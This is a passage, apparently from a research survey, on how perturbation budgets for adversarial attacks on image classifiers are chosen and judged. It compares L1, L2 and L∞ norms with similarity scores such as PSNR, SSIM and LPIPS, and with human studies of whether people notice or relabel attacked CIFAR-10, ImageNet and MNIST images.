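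The scores also depend on the attack. At the same budget of 12, AutoAttack's L1 version gave 28.8 dB and an LPIPS of 0.0096. It fooled the model on about 822 images, including many on which PGD failed, so the two attacks' averages also cover different sets of images.

### Capping the change to each value

If the bright dots make L1 attacks visible, an evaluator could forbid them and keep the L1 budget. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026) measured how much this reduces attack success. It capped the change to each colour value at 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 or 2/255 to find the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success. The tests covered three L1 attacks on six standard models, with an L1 budget of 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet.

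A cap of 32/255 or less was enough in all 18 combinations, and 8/255 or less was enough in 11 of them. At the selected caps, the largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%, and the effective number of changed values nearly tripled. The attack has to apply the cap while it runs. Clipping finished perturbations to 16/255 instead reduced the success rate of one CIFAR-10 attack to 46.7%, compared with 92.2% when the attack ran under the cap.

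On ImageNet, the study also compared LPIPS for a standard ResNet-50:

| L1 attack | Cap | Success, uncapped → capped | Median LPIPS, uncapped → capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 4/255 | 89.4% → 85.5% | 0.0155 → 0.0049 |
| SLIDE | 8/255 | 86.6% → 83.7% | 0.0098 → 0.0073 |
| FMN | 8/255 | 90.1% → 88.6% | 0.0041 → 0.0025 |

DISTS, another score based on network activations, also fell, by 18% to 62%. The decreases remained when the comparison included only images on which both versions of an attack had fooled the model. No one tested whether people found the capped changes harder to see.

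Capping the change to each pixel value limits squared error, because ‖δ‖₂² can't exceed the cap times ‖δ‖₁. With a cap of 8/255, the lowest possible PSNR for an L1 budget of 12 on CIFAR-10 rises from 24.1 to 39.1 dB, close to the 40.9 dB minimum for the usual L2 budget.

The 95% criterion can be misleading when the uncapped attack is weak. On the ImageNet transformer ViT-B/16, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap, 78.8% with a cap of 32/255 and 67.3% at the selected cap of 4/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack must have failed to find many adversarial examples. The success rate at the selected cap was only 85% of the highest rate.

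Attacks on defended models need much looser caps. For a CIFAR-10 network trained against all three norms, the tightest acceptable cap was 64/255. For two networks trained against L∞ changes, one on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, APGD lost more than 5% of its success even at 64/255. These networks have learned to resist small changes to every value, so an L1 attack needs large changes. Capping L1 attacks to make them less visible would therefore make the test easier for the very models whose L1 weakness evaluators want to measure.

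### What an average leaves out

An average SSIM of 0.944, as in the L1 row above, could mean that every window scores 0.944, or that 90% of the windows are untouched and the other 10% score 0.44. In the second case, a viewer may well notice the damage. LPIPS also averages over positions in this way.

Researchers then average the scores over images. *RAID* reports a mean LPIPS of 0.09 at L∞ 8/255 and 0.24 at 16/255, with standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.13. An image one standard deviation above the mean at 8/255 scores 0.16, and one that far below the mean at 16/255 scores 0.11. Some images are therefore more distorted at the smaller budget than others are at the larger one. A limit on the 95th percentile, for example, would restrict distortion in the worst images, which a limit on the mean does not do.

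If every attack uses the full L2 budget of 0.5, every CIFAR-10 image has a PSNR of 40.9 dB, so PSNR can't show which images a viewer would find altered.

### Scores that disagree

Similarity thresholds do not transfer well between settings. *T-MLA* (2025), a paper on attacking neural image compression, treats changes with an LPIPS below 0.01 as invisible and calls this threshold widely accepted. All three PGD attacks in the CIFAR-10 table score below it, including the L1 attack, which leaves obvious coloured pixels. RAID's mean LPIPS of 0.09 at 8/255 is nine times the threshold, although its budget is almost the same as the L∞ budget in the table.

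On ImageNet, with all budgets halved, Tran and colleagues found that PSNR and LPIPS gave different rankings of the PGD attacks. The L∞ attack had a far worse PSNR than the L1 attack (37.3 against 50.2 dB) but a better LPIPS (0.0003 against 0.0009). The LPIPS figure for L∞ may be wrong, because AutoAttack at the same L∞ budget had almost the same PSNR (36.8 dB) but an LPIPS more than 100 times as high (0.0410).

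*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) gives a reason to distrust LPIPS at small budgets in particular. People notice noise less in busy parts of an image, and their sensitivity also depends on background brightness. For small distortions, LPIPS captured these two effects less well than hand-built models of vision from research on compression and watermarks. Because similarity scores can conflict, *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine of them for each attack. This makes it harder to select only a flattering score, but doesn't establish which score is right.

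*SCOOTER* (2025) compared 15 scores with human ratings of adversarial images, given on a five-step scale from definitely modified to definitely real. The images came from six attacks that recolour a photograph or regenerate it with an image generator, without a norm limit. A learned score called TOPIQ did best overall, and its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for one attack. For each of the other five attacks, no score had a correlation above 0.27. PSNR had the highest correlation for one of those five, at 0.15.

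Random variation in the ratings lowers such correlations, and some attacks had only about two ratings per image. This can't fully explain the low correlations, because the best correlation was only 0.10 for an attack with about ten ratings per image. Participants also judged whether an image looked modified, usually without seeing the original, whereas these scores measure distance from the original. A convincing photograph that differs greatly from the original should therefore look unmodified to people but score badly. The results are a strong warning about attacks that produce such images, but weaker evidence about faint noise.

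### Attacks on the scores themselves

LPIPS is computed by a neural network, so an attacker can manipulate it much as they would a classifier. *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) demonstrates two such attacks. The first pulled an image towards a completely different picture while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. The results looked nothing like the originals. The second kept the L2 change small and raised the LPIPS distance as far as possible. With the VGG version of LPIPS, nearly identical images ended up about three times as far apart as unrelated photographs usually are.

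If the attacker's budget is a limit on LPIPS, the attacker can search for very different images that still get a low LPIPS score. If LPIPS is only used to measure finished attacks, an attack on the classifier may raise the score by accident. appliedAI tested for this by attacking a VGG-16 classifier with L∞ PGD at a budget of 0.05, then comparing LPIPS for the attacked images with LPIPS for clean images given perturbations made for other pictures. When LPIPS also used VGG-16, the attacked images scored clearly higher, although the two kinds of noise looked similar. When it used AlexNet, the difference almost disappeared. An evaluator can therefore reduce the problem by choosing an LPIPS network unlike the model under attack. This did not work for attacks limited by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far brightness has to move across the image, because they shifted the AlexNet scores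 too.

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, measured how often a small attack reverses a score's verdict. They took 12,227 examples in which every participant had agreed on which of two distorted images was closer to a reference. PGD then changed the image that the score preferred by at most 3.8/255 per value, until the score preferred the other one:

| Score | Agreed with people before the attack | Still agreed afterwards |
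|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 79.7% | 60.5% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 37.5% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 20.4% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 10.5% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 72.4% |

LPIPS agreed with people more often than L2 distance did on ordinary distortions but far less often under attack. DISTS did well in both cases. Ghildyal and Liu looked at the attacked images themselves and assumed that people would not change their minds about them.

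### More robust scores

Kettunen and colleagues' remedy, E-LPIPS, averages LPIPS over many random shifts, flips, recolourings and rescalings of both images, so an attacker has to fool the network on all of them at once. Under LPIPS, the attack had pushed near-identical images to three times the usual distance between unrelated photographs, but under E-LPIPS it reached only 0.63 times that distance. E-LPIPS still agreed with human judgments at least as well as LPIPS did.

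Later work changes the network itself. *LipSim* (2023) showed that tiny perturbations also fool DreamSim, a newer learned score, and built a network that limits how far a change of a given L2 size can move its features. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, adversarially trained CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. They tested how often each score picked the same image as people did, with and without an L∞ attack of 4/255 on the reference image. NIGHTS compares images that differ in features such as pose and shape, while BAPPS compares small patches with distortions such as blur:

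| Score | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS (adversarially trained LPIPS) | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

Robust CLIP performs much better on NIGHTS. On BAPPS, which comes closer to testing whether noise is visible, the attack still reduces its accuracy to below the 50% expected from guessing.

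Robust CLIP also has a drawback for setting budgets. Its training used changes of up to 4/255, so the network learned to disregard changes of that size, whether or not people can see them. Using its low scores to argue that a budget of 4/255 keeps images similar would therefore be circular.

### Setting budgets to an equal score

An evaluator could still use a score to make budgets in different norms more comparable. They would choose a target score, attack the same images under each norm, and search for the budget at which the attacked images reach the target.

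The CIFAR-10 table allows a rough matching of budgets across norms, with L∞ 0.03 as the reference. To match the reference PSNR of 31.3 dB, the L2 budget would have to rise from 0.5 to about 1.5. Kettunen and colleagues calculated that LPIPS grows with the square of the change when changes are small, so raising the L2 attack's LPIPS from 0.0010 to the reference value of 0.0076 would take a budget √7.6 times as large, or about 1.4. Both results are roughly three times the conventional L2 budget and nearly twice the one that Xia and colleagues found. The L1 budget would stay close to 12.

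That L1 result depends on matching the average image that PGD produced. A stricter rule would require every allowed change to score at least 30.1 dB, the PSNR of changing every value by 8/255. The L1 budget could then be only about 3, because a larger one would let the attacker move more than three values across their full range, which would score below 30.1 dB. With PSNR, this rule sets the same L2 limit for all three norms.

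Equal scores indicate that budgets are equally visible only if the score reflects how visible people find scattered dots and faint overall noise. Tran and colleagues' description of the L1 images suggests that PSNR and LPIPS do not reflect this. Comparing budgets by score also assumes that the attack has not distorted the score, and that budgets matched on one model and one attack also match on others.

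Even a perfect similarity measure would not determine how large the budgets should be. On CIFAR-10, L∞ 4/255 and L2 0.87 have the same PSNR if the attacker uses both in full, and so do L∞ 16/255 and L2 3.5. Choosing between these pairs requires knowing the score at which people start to see a difference.

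## Whether people notice the change

The just-noticeable difference, a term from psychology, is the smallest change that an observer detects. It varies between people and images, so researchers estimate it by showing altered images to many people. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used this measure in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* to test whether any norm matches what people notice. Of the 32 papers they surveyed, 27 used norms to limit attacks, and half of those did so because other papers had.

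### Raising the change until it shows

Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants saw ImageNet photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels (268,203 values). Each photograph could change in ten ways. Eight of them moved a fixed set of values towards mid-grey, all by the same number of brightness steps:

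| Values changed | Where |
|---|---|
| 1 | The red value of the centre pixel, or of a random pixel |
| 288 | Red values of random pixels; red values around the eyes; all values of 96 random pixels; all values in a central 8-by-12 rectangle |
| 30,603 | All values in a central square, 101 pixels wide |
| 268,203 | The whole image |

The other two followed adversarial examples made against the Inception V3 classifier, one with PGD and one with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack.

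Participants started from the original image and pressed a key to strengthen the change one step at a time. They submitted the image when the difference became just noticeable. They could step back to see the original, or give up if they saw nothing after 128 steps. Four extra trials checked attention with a photograph that stayed the same until step 20 and then turned very noisy. Sen and colleagues dropped anyone who submitted one of these before step 18 or after step 22, which left 42 people.

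### One test for every norm

If people noticed changes according to some norm, all just-noticeable changes to a photograph would have the same size in that norm. A change that moves s values by a steps each has the p-norm

(s · aᵖ)^(1/p) = a · s^(1/p).

Two changes with the same s therefore have the same size only if a is also the same, whatever the value of p. On the cat, participants noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at a median of 62 steps, but a change to 288 red values around the eyes at 37. A gap this large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 experiments if the two changes were equally noticeable, so the result rules out every p-norm at once. (L0 fails more simply, because it is 288 at every strength.)

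Colour also affected how soon people noticed a change. On the panda image, they noticed changes to the red values of 288 random pixels at a median of 57.5 steps, and changes to all three values of 96 random pixels at a median of 31, although both change 288 values. The panda results also contradicted the prediction that people notice a change sooner when it covers more of the image. People noticed the central square at 6 steps and the whole-image change at 9.5, perhaps because the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white fur.

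Sen and colleagues also tested the common norms one by one. Sizes here are in brightness steps from 0 to 255:

| Norm | Photograph | Change noticed at a small size | Change noticed at a large size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Panda | 96 random pixels: 8,928 | FGSM: 1,068,581 | 120 |
| L2 | Macaw | PGD: 1,049 | Whole image: 4,402 | 4.2 |
| L∞ | Cat | Central square: 12 | Central rectangle: 35 | 2.9 |

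The FGSM figure is about 4 steps per value when spread over all 268,203 values. FGSM changes nearly every value by the same amount, so the median participant noticed the attack on the panda at about L∞ 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget.

The 3-norm, the cube root of the sum of cubed changes, fitted best. For the cat's square and rectangle, the larger just-noticeable size is 36 times the smaller one in L1, 3.5 times in L2 and 2.9 times in L∞, but only 1.6 times in the 3-norm. Sen and colleagues compared measures by dividing each just-noticeable size by the size of the whole photograph and looking for the smallest standard deviation. This method favours measures in which just-noticeable changes are small relative to the photograph. For example, sizes of 1% and 3% have a smaller standard deviation than sizes of 10% and 15%, even though 3% is three times 1% and 15% is only 1.5 times 10%. The 3-norm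 also doesn't account for people noticing changes around the eyes sooner.

The experiment used only three photographs, and everyone saw the trials in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected some kinds of change more than others. Participants could also look back at the original photograph, which a person checking images for attacks may not have.

A norm can be a poor measure of perceived difference and still provide a safe budget. If nobody notices any change within L∞ 1/255, that budget meets the strictest standard, even though people also fail to notice many larger changes.

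### Same or different?

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi measured how often people noticed finished attacks at fixed budgets. Participants saw an image for one second, a blank screen for 250 milliseconds and another image for one second, then said whether the two images were the same. The procedure comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced LPIPS. The advantage of this procedure is that every answer is right or wrong, whereas people asked which of two images looks closer to a third can decide for themselves what to compare.

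The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs of ImageNet photographs. It covered seven attacks, each at three budgets and each aimed at a classifier trained to resist it. JPEG attacks alter the compressed form of an image, StAdv shifts pixels and ReColorAdv changes colours. PPGD and LPA search for adversarial examples within a limit on LPIPS. The percentages show how often people answered "different":

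| Attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 2/255: 7% | 4/255: 11% | 8/255: 39% |
| L2 | 2.4: 8% | 4.7: 12% | 9.4: 51% |
| JPEG | 0.0625: 6% | 0.125: 16% | 0.25: 51% |
| StAdv | 0.025: 8% | 0.05: 17% | 0.1: 37% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.03: 14% | 0.06: 42% | 0.12: 75% |
| PPGD | 0.25: 7% | 0.5: 9% | 1: 25% |
| LPA | 0.25: 14% | 0.5: 27% | 1: 45% |

People also answered "different" for 4.1% of identical pairs, so the 7% at L∞ 2/255 is barely above the rate of false alarms.

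Laidlaw and colleagues describe the budgets within each column as similarly visible, but the visibility of the medium ones ranges from 9% to 42%. Some budgets in different columns match more closely. For example, medium recolouring is about as visible as the large L∞ attack.

Matched budgets can expose a weakness that isn't apparent from how often people notice the changes. A network trained against L∞ changes kept 55.7% accuracy under an L∞ attack with a budget of 4/255 but only 3.7% under an L2 attack with a budget of 4.7, although people noticed the two attacks almost equally often.

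The average LPIPS for each attack and budget, computed with AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with the detection rate. LPIPS from an untrained network had a weaker correlation, and L2 distance had the weakest. A correlation between 21 averages is weak evidence about individual images. The averages also leave some differences unexplained. With the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, people noticed 9% of PPGD images and 27% of LPA images, perhaps because LPA gets closer to the limit.

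### Why the two studies disagree about networks

Sen and colleagues rejected a network-based distance along with SSIM and the norms. In the macaw image, scattered red dots became just noticeable at a network-based distance of 1.8, while the PGD attack became just noticeable at 13.6.

They took this distance from the last hidden layer of Inception V3, the network that PGD had attacked. An attack pushes that layer towards a wrong answer whether or not people can see the change, so the distance will be large for attacks and small for harmless dots. LPIPS with AlexNet avoids this problem because AlexNet was not attacked. appliedAI's tests of LPIPS with the two kinds of network support this explanation.

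LPIPS also compares several layers, including early ones that respond to edges and colours. Sen and colleagues tested whether a distance was equal for all just-noticeable changes, including dots and rectangles, while Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether it rose with visibility across attacks. A distance that overstated every attack by the same factor would fail the first test but pass the second.

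These differences could account for the whole disagreement, but neither study varied them one at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPIPS from an ordinary ResNet-50 worked almost as well as LPIPS from AlexNet. The classifiers under attack were also ResNet-50s, but adversarial training had given them different weights, so sharing an architecture may do little harm. Sen and colleagues published their data, so other researchers could compute AlexNet LPIPS for the same just-noticeable images.

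### Working back from a detection rate

Xia and colleagues chose a budget from a model's accuracy and then looked at the images. With detection data, an evaluator can work in the opposite order:

1. Choose the highest acceptable detection rate.
2. For each attack, find the budget at which people detect it at that rate.
3. Measure the model's accuracy at those budgets.

The results from Laidlaw and colleagues are enough for a rough example with a target of 25%. People noticed 11% of L∞ attacks at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. The target is halfway between these rates, so a straight line gives a budget of 6/255. The accuracies below come from the same kind of interpolation, and each belongs to a model trained against the attack in question:

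| Attack | Budget at 25% detection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 6/255 | 50% |
| L2 | 6.3 | 31% |
| JPEG | 0.16 | 70% |
| StAdv | 0.07 | 57% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.04 | 79% |
| PPGD | 1.0 | 8% |
| LPA | 0.46 | 5% |

At equal visibility, LPA is far more damaging than every other attack except PPGD, and recolouring is the least damaging. The L∞ accuracy is the least certain figure, because the success rate printed for 8/255 (55.7%) is identical to the accuracy at 4/255 and may be a copying error.

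The same data show that budgets set by Xia and colleagues' rule are not necessarily equally visible. At the medium budgets, an ordinary network had 0.0% accuracy against the L∞, L2, JPEG and StAdv attacks, so the rule would give these budgets or smaller ones. People noticed 11% to 17% of the changes at these medium budgets. The network still had 2.4% accuracy against recolouring at the medium budget of 0.06, so the rule would give a larger budget, although people already noticed 42% of the changes at 0.06.

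A proper version of step 2 would test more than three budgets and fit a curve. *Learning to Observe* (2019) did this for changes in the exposure of a single object. Observers saw the original and altered photographs side by side and had to pick the original. A curve fitted to each observer's answers for each image gave the exposure change at which the observer would reach a chosen success rate. Guessing is right half the time, so the chosen rate has to be well above 50%.

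Thresholds for each image matter because an average detection rate of 25% could mean that a quarter of viewers notice every change, or that every viewer notices the change in a quarter of the images. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* estimates a just-noticeable difference for every pixel. Its method allows larger changes in textured areas and accounts for the eye being more sensitive to changes in red and green than in blue. An evaluator could scale ε the same way, but would then depend on a model of vision instead of direct measurements.

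Budgets set from detection have an advantage over those of Kang and colleagues because they don't grow when defences improve, but they can still depend on the model under attack. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) reports that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to fool a robust network reliably. A detection rate, like Xia and colleagues' figure, covers only images that an attack produced.

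Evaluators choose how often people may notice the change, and that choice can determine which defence looks better. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka tested two versions of their defence on photographs of birds. At L∞ 1/255, which people almost always missed, the first version scored 44.0% and the second 42.7%. At 4/255, which people noticed more often than not, the first scored 13.7% and the second 19.6%.

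A detection rate is too strict a test if images only have to look similar. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), 18 people compared attacked images with the originals in a laboratory with controlled lighting. They used a five-point scale from "very annoying" to "imperceptible", which included a grade for changes that were perceptible but not annoying. An evaluator could set the budget at the perturbation size that receives that grade.

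### The same budget in different experiments

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give very different detection rates for the same L∞ budget. Redgrave and Czajka's participants looked for perturbations in single photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared pairs of face photographs side by side and chose among three answers. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which studies attacks on models that answer questions about images, participants labelled 25 attacked and 25 clean images.

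| Experiment | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in sequence, one second each (Laidlaw and colleagues) | 11% | 39% | – |
| Single bird photographs | over 50% | over 80% | – |
| Face photographs side by side | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% |
| Single images, half of them clean | – | 27.4% | 42% |

The rates are not directly comparable. The 35% for faces is close to what guessing among three answers would give. Four fifths of the bird images contained a perturbation, so a participant who often answered "perturbed" would score well. In the study where half the images were clean, people wrongly flagged 6.9% of clean images in the 8/255 test and 2% in the 16/255 test.

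The table doesn't show a clear effect of seeing the original, though it should make a change easier to notice. The highest and lowest rates at 8/255 both come from images shown without the original. Participants in the bird study had some help, though. They first saw examples of perturbed images, then saw each photograph at all five strengths, including zero, so they could compare versions from memory.

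Longer viewing probably also helps people notice the change. Sen and colleagues set no time limit and let participants return to the original with one or more key presses, and their median participant noticed FGSM on the panda at about 4/255. Laidlaw and colleagues showed each image for one second, and fewer than half of their participants noticed attacks at 8/255. But the studies also used different attacks and photographs, and none of these experiments varied only the viewing time or only the access to the original.

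A larger gap in the evidence is that these experiments used images with many more pixels than CIFAR-10's. If an image is 8 centimetres wide on a screen, each pixel is 2.5 millimetres wide in a 32-pixel image and less than 0.4 millimetres wide in a 224-pixel one. Viewers may blend together pixel-level changes in the 224-pixel image but still see them in the 32-pixel one, so a detection rate for large photographs can't be assumed to hold for CIFAR-10.

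Image size also affects the budget needed to defeat a model. Redgrave and Czajka's ordinary ResNet-50 had only 0.15% accuracy on the bird photographs at 1/255, so Xia and colleagues' rule would give a budget of at most 1/255, which people rarely notice. On the small images of CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 had 6.5% accuracy at 2/255 and below 1% at 4/255. For large photographs, the search can therefore return a budget that passes the strictest test of similarity.

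The attack itself can matter more than any of these conditions. In another experiment in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, ten people saw images from four attacks, all at 16/255, and picked the half that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and 30% and 32% from two versions of M-Attack. All the images were perturbed, so these percentages rank the attacks and are not detection rates. Average change explains only part of the ranking, because SSA-CWA changed pixel values slightly more than AnyAttack did, yet people picked its images much less often.

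Attacks confined to a small patch vary even more in how noticeable they are. In a study for *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a machine-learning background compared clean and attacked images side by side. They identified 94.5% of the images attacked with an ordinary PGD-based patch method, but only 4.2% of those attacked with a method designed to hide the patch.

### Realistic images and unnoticed changes

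In some studies, people choose which of two images looks more realistic. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced StAdv, reports that people who saw the original and attacked images side by side for two seconds chose the attacked one 47% of the time. The paper calls the attacked images almost indistinguishable from natural ones, since people who couldn't tell them apart would choose the attacked one 50% of the time. With 2,740 answers, however, 47% is about three standard errors below 50%, so people could tell them apart slightly better than chance. A realistic image can also differ visibly from its original. People in Laidlaw and colleagues' study noticed between 8% and 37% of StAdv changes, depending on the budget.

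Studies of recolouring attacks also conflict. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), people saw pairs of images for three seconds and chose the one recoloured by an attack called cAdv as the realistic one 47.6% of the time. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija and colleagues had 346 people rate images from six attacks, including cAdv, and all six attacks failed a test of imperceptibility. These attacks had to fool an adversarially trained network, which may have required stronger recolouring.

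SCOOTER also sets a higher standard of proof. A study with five participants might find no significant difference between clean and attacked images because it is too small. Fazlija and colleagues therefore use an equivalence test, in which researchers choose the largest difference they would tolerate and then have to show that the true difference is smaller. They allowed a difference of 0.2 points on a rating scale from −2 to +2. In one of their experiments, real photographs averaged 0.92, so passing the test required enough data to show that attacked images averaged between 0.72 and 1.12.

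An evaluator could apply the same test to a budget. If the evaluator tolerated a detection rate up to five percentage points above the false-alarm rate, L∞ 4/255 would fail on Laidlaw and colleagues' data, because its 11% detection rate is about seven points above the 4.1% false-alarm rate. At 2/255 the gap is three points, so that budget could pass if there were enough answers to rule out a gap of five.

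## Whether people still give attacked images the same label

People who notice a change to an image may still give it the same label, which is all a fair measure of robust accuracy requires.

### One budget, two kinds of attack

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked 399 people to label 25 images each, choosing from ten labels. Separate groups saw the original and altered versions, so nobody could compare the two. If the groups disagree about what an image contains, its two versions can't look alike, but the versions may still differ visibly when the groups agree.

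For each norm, one group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool only a model, and a third saw images altered to mislead people as well. All the attacks targeted the defended networks of Mądry and colleagues. For L0, a team member edited 75 MNIST digits by hand, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. For L2 and L∞, Sharif and colleagues attacked 100 CIFAR-10 images twice at the same budget. They steered one attack towards a high SSIM score and the other towards a low one. The percentages show how often participants chose the original label:

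| Norm and data set | Size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the model | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | About 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the L2 and L∞ rows, the last two columns use the same model and budget, so the budget alone does not determine whether people still give an image the same label. The last column is the relevant one for a claim about every image within a budget. A figure of examples, like Xia and colleagues', can't support such a claim.

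The two CIFAR-10 budgets are large, though. The L2 budget is twelve times the conventional 0.5, and the L∞ budget is about three times the conventional 8/255. Sharif and colleagues found no earlier upper limit for L2, so they chose 6 by trial, and they acknowledge that smaller budgets might be safe. Their results are evidence against ranges that extend to L∞ 0.1, such as Dai and colleagues', but they did not test 8/255.

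### When the class changes and the model's answer does not

Evaluators usually look for image changes that alter the model's prediction but not the true class. A change can also make people see a new class while the model's prediction stays the same. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) studies these cases, called invariance-based adversarial examples.

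The same five researchers developed the idea further in a second paper. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write O(x) for the label that people give to x, with O(x) = ⊥ if they can't label it. An altered image x* within the budget is an invariance-based example if

f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) ≠ ⊥,

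where f is the model and x an image that it classifies correctly. The smallest change that turns x into another class has size

ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : O(x + δ) is neither y nor ⊥ },

where y is the original label.

Both papers construct such images from MNIST without using the model under test. The L0 version works as follows:

1. Take the training digits of every other class and make copies that are slightly rotated, shifted, sheared or resized.
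2. Find the copy that differs from the original digit in the fewest pixels.
3. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than half the brightness range, and sort them into clusters.
4. Apply different combinations of these clusters to the original.
5. Use an image-generating network to pick the result that looks most like the new class.

The method needed only one of three clusters to turn an 8 into a 3, and leaving out the other two kept the change small. The L∞ version moves each pixel's value towards that of the same pixel in a digit of another class, by at most the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

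Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration succeeded if they agreed on a new label, with a threshold of 70% agreement:

| Change | Made by | Share with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels | Algorithm | 55% |
| L∞ 0.3 | Algorithm | 21% |
| L∞ 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| L∞ 0.4 | Algorithm | 37% |
| L∞ 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

Some of these figures are uncertain because Jacobsen and colleagues give 55% and 21% in their table but 48 and 14 out of 100 in their text. The L0 figure of 48 fits their other counts, since 34 images kept their label and 18 had no agreed label, which brings the total to 100. The higher figures may also include images whose most common label was new but fell short of 70% agreement.

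Even a 14% rate of changed labels is a problem at L∞ 0.3, because 0.3 is the usual MNIST budget and is below the limit of 0.369 set by the distances between classes. In the two rows for 0.4, the algorithm changed the label of 37% of its digits, while a person with an image editor changed 88%, so a search can miss many label changes that are possible within the budget.

### What an oversized budget rewards

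If an attacker can turn a 3 into a clear 5 within the budget, the evaluation still marks "3" as correct and "5" as wrong, so it rewards models for missing the change.

Let v be the share of test images whose human label an attacker can change within the budget. A model that agreed with people on every image would have a robust accuracy of at most 1 − v. The handmade digits suggest that v is about 88% at L∞ 0.4, so this model's robust accuracy would be at most about 12%. Allowing for the small sample of 50, the maximum is still below 25%.

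Yet one published defence has a proven accuracy of at least 87% at this budget. The proof is correct, but accuracy here means matching the original label, and people often label the altered image differently. On the 100 digits that the algorithm altered at 0.4, the model gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people on 63%. On the handmade digits, it agreed with people on only 12%.

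Tramèr and colleagues also compared models on the digits whose human label had changed. At L∞ 0.4, an undefended network gave 51% of them the new label, and an L∞-trained network gave 16% the new label. At 0.3, the figures were 33% and 0%. The comparison at 0.3 uses only about 21 images, and Jacobsen and colleagues' undefended network also scored 0% at that budget.

Stronger evidence comes from a wider test by Tramèr and colleagues, who trained networks at L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. On the altered digits, networks agreed with people less as the training budget grew, and one trained at 0.2 already agreed less than an undefended network. A smaller training budget therefore reduces this disagreement but doesn't remove it.

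A network can learn this behaviour because it does not lower accuracy on ordinary test data. Tramèr and Boneh found one example, a brightness shortcut, in an MNIST network. In the simplest form of this shortcut, the network first turns every pixel black or white. Jacobsen and colleagues show that a digit people read as a 1 and another they read as a 4 can then become identical. Tramèr and colleagues give a second shortcut, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This number helps predict whether an MNIST digit is an 8, even after noise of 0.4, although it does not define an 8.

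### The images that defeat a strong CIFAR-10 model

People also label some attacked images differently at the conventional CIFAR-10 budget of L∞ 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at this budget, about three points above the previous record. They also fitted curves to predict how accuracy grows with model size, data and computation. The curves levelled off near 90%, so they looked at the attacked images to see whether people would do better.

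The network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, labelled the attacked versions of these images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the clean versions. Their accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower on the attacked images on average, and at least 21 points lower for each person.

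Bartoldson and colleagues count an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 invalid. The researchers call 39% of the invalid images deceptive because the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class. They call the rest ambiguous because no object was clear.

Their two main results come from simple arithmetic:

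| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Network's accuracy, all images | 7,371 / 10,000 | 73.71% |
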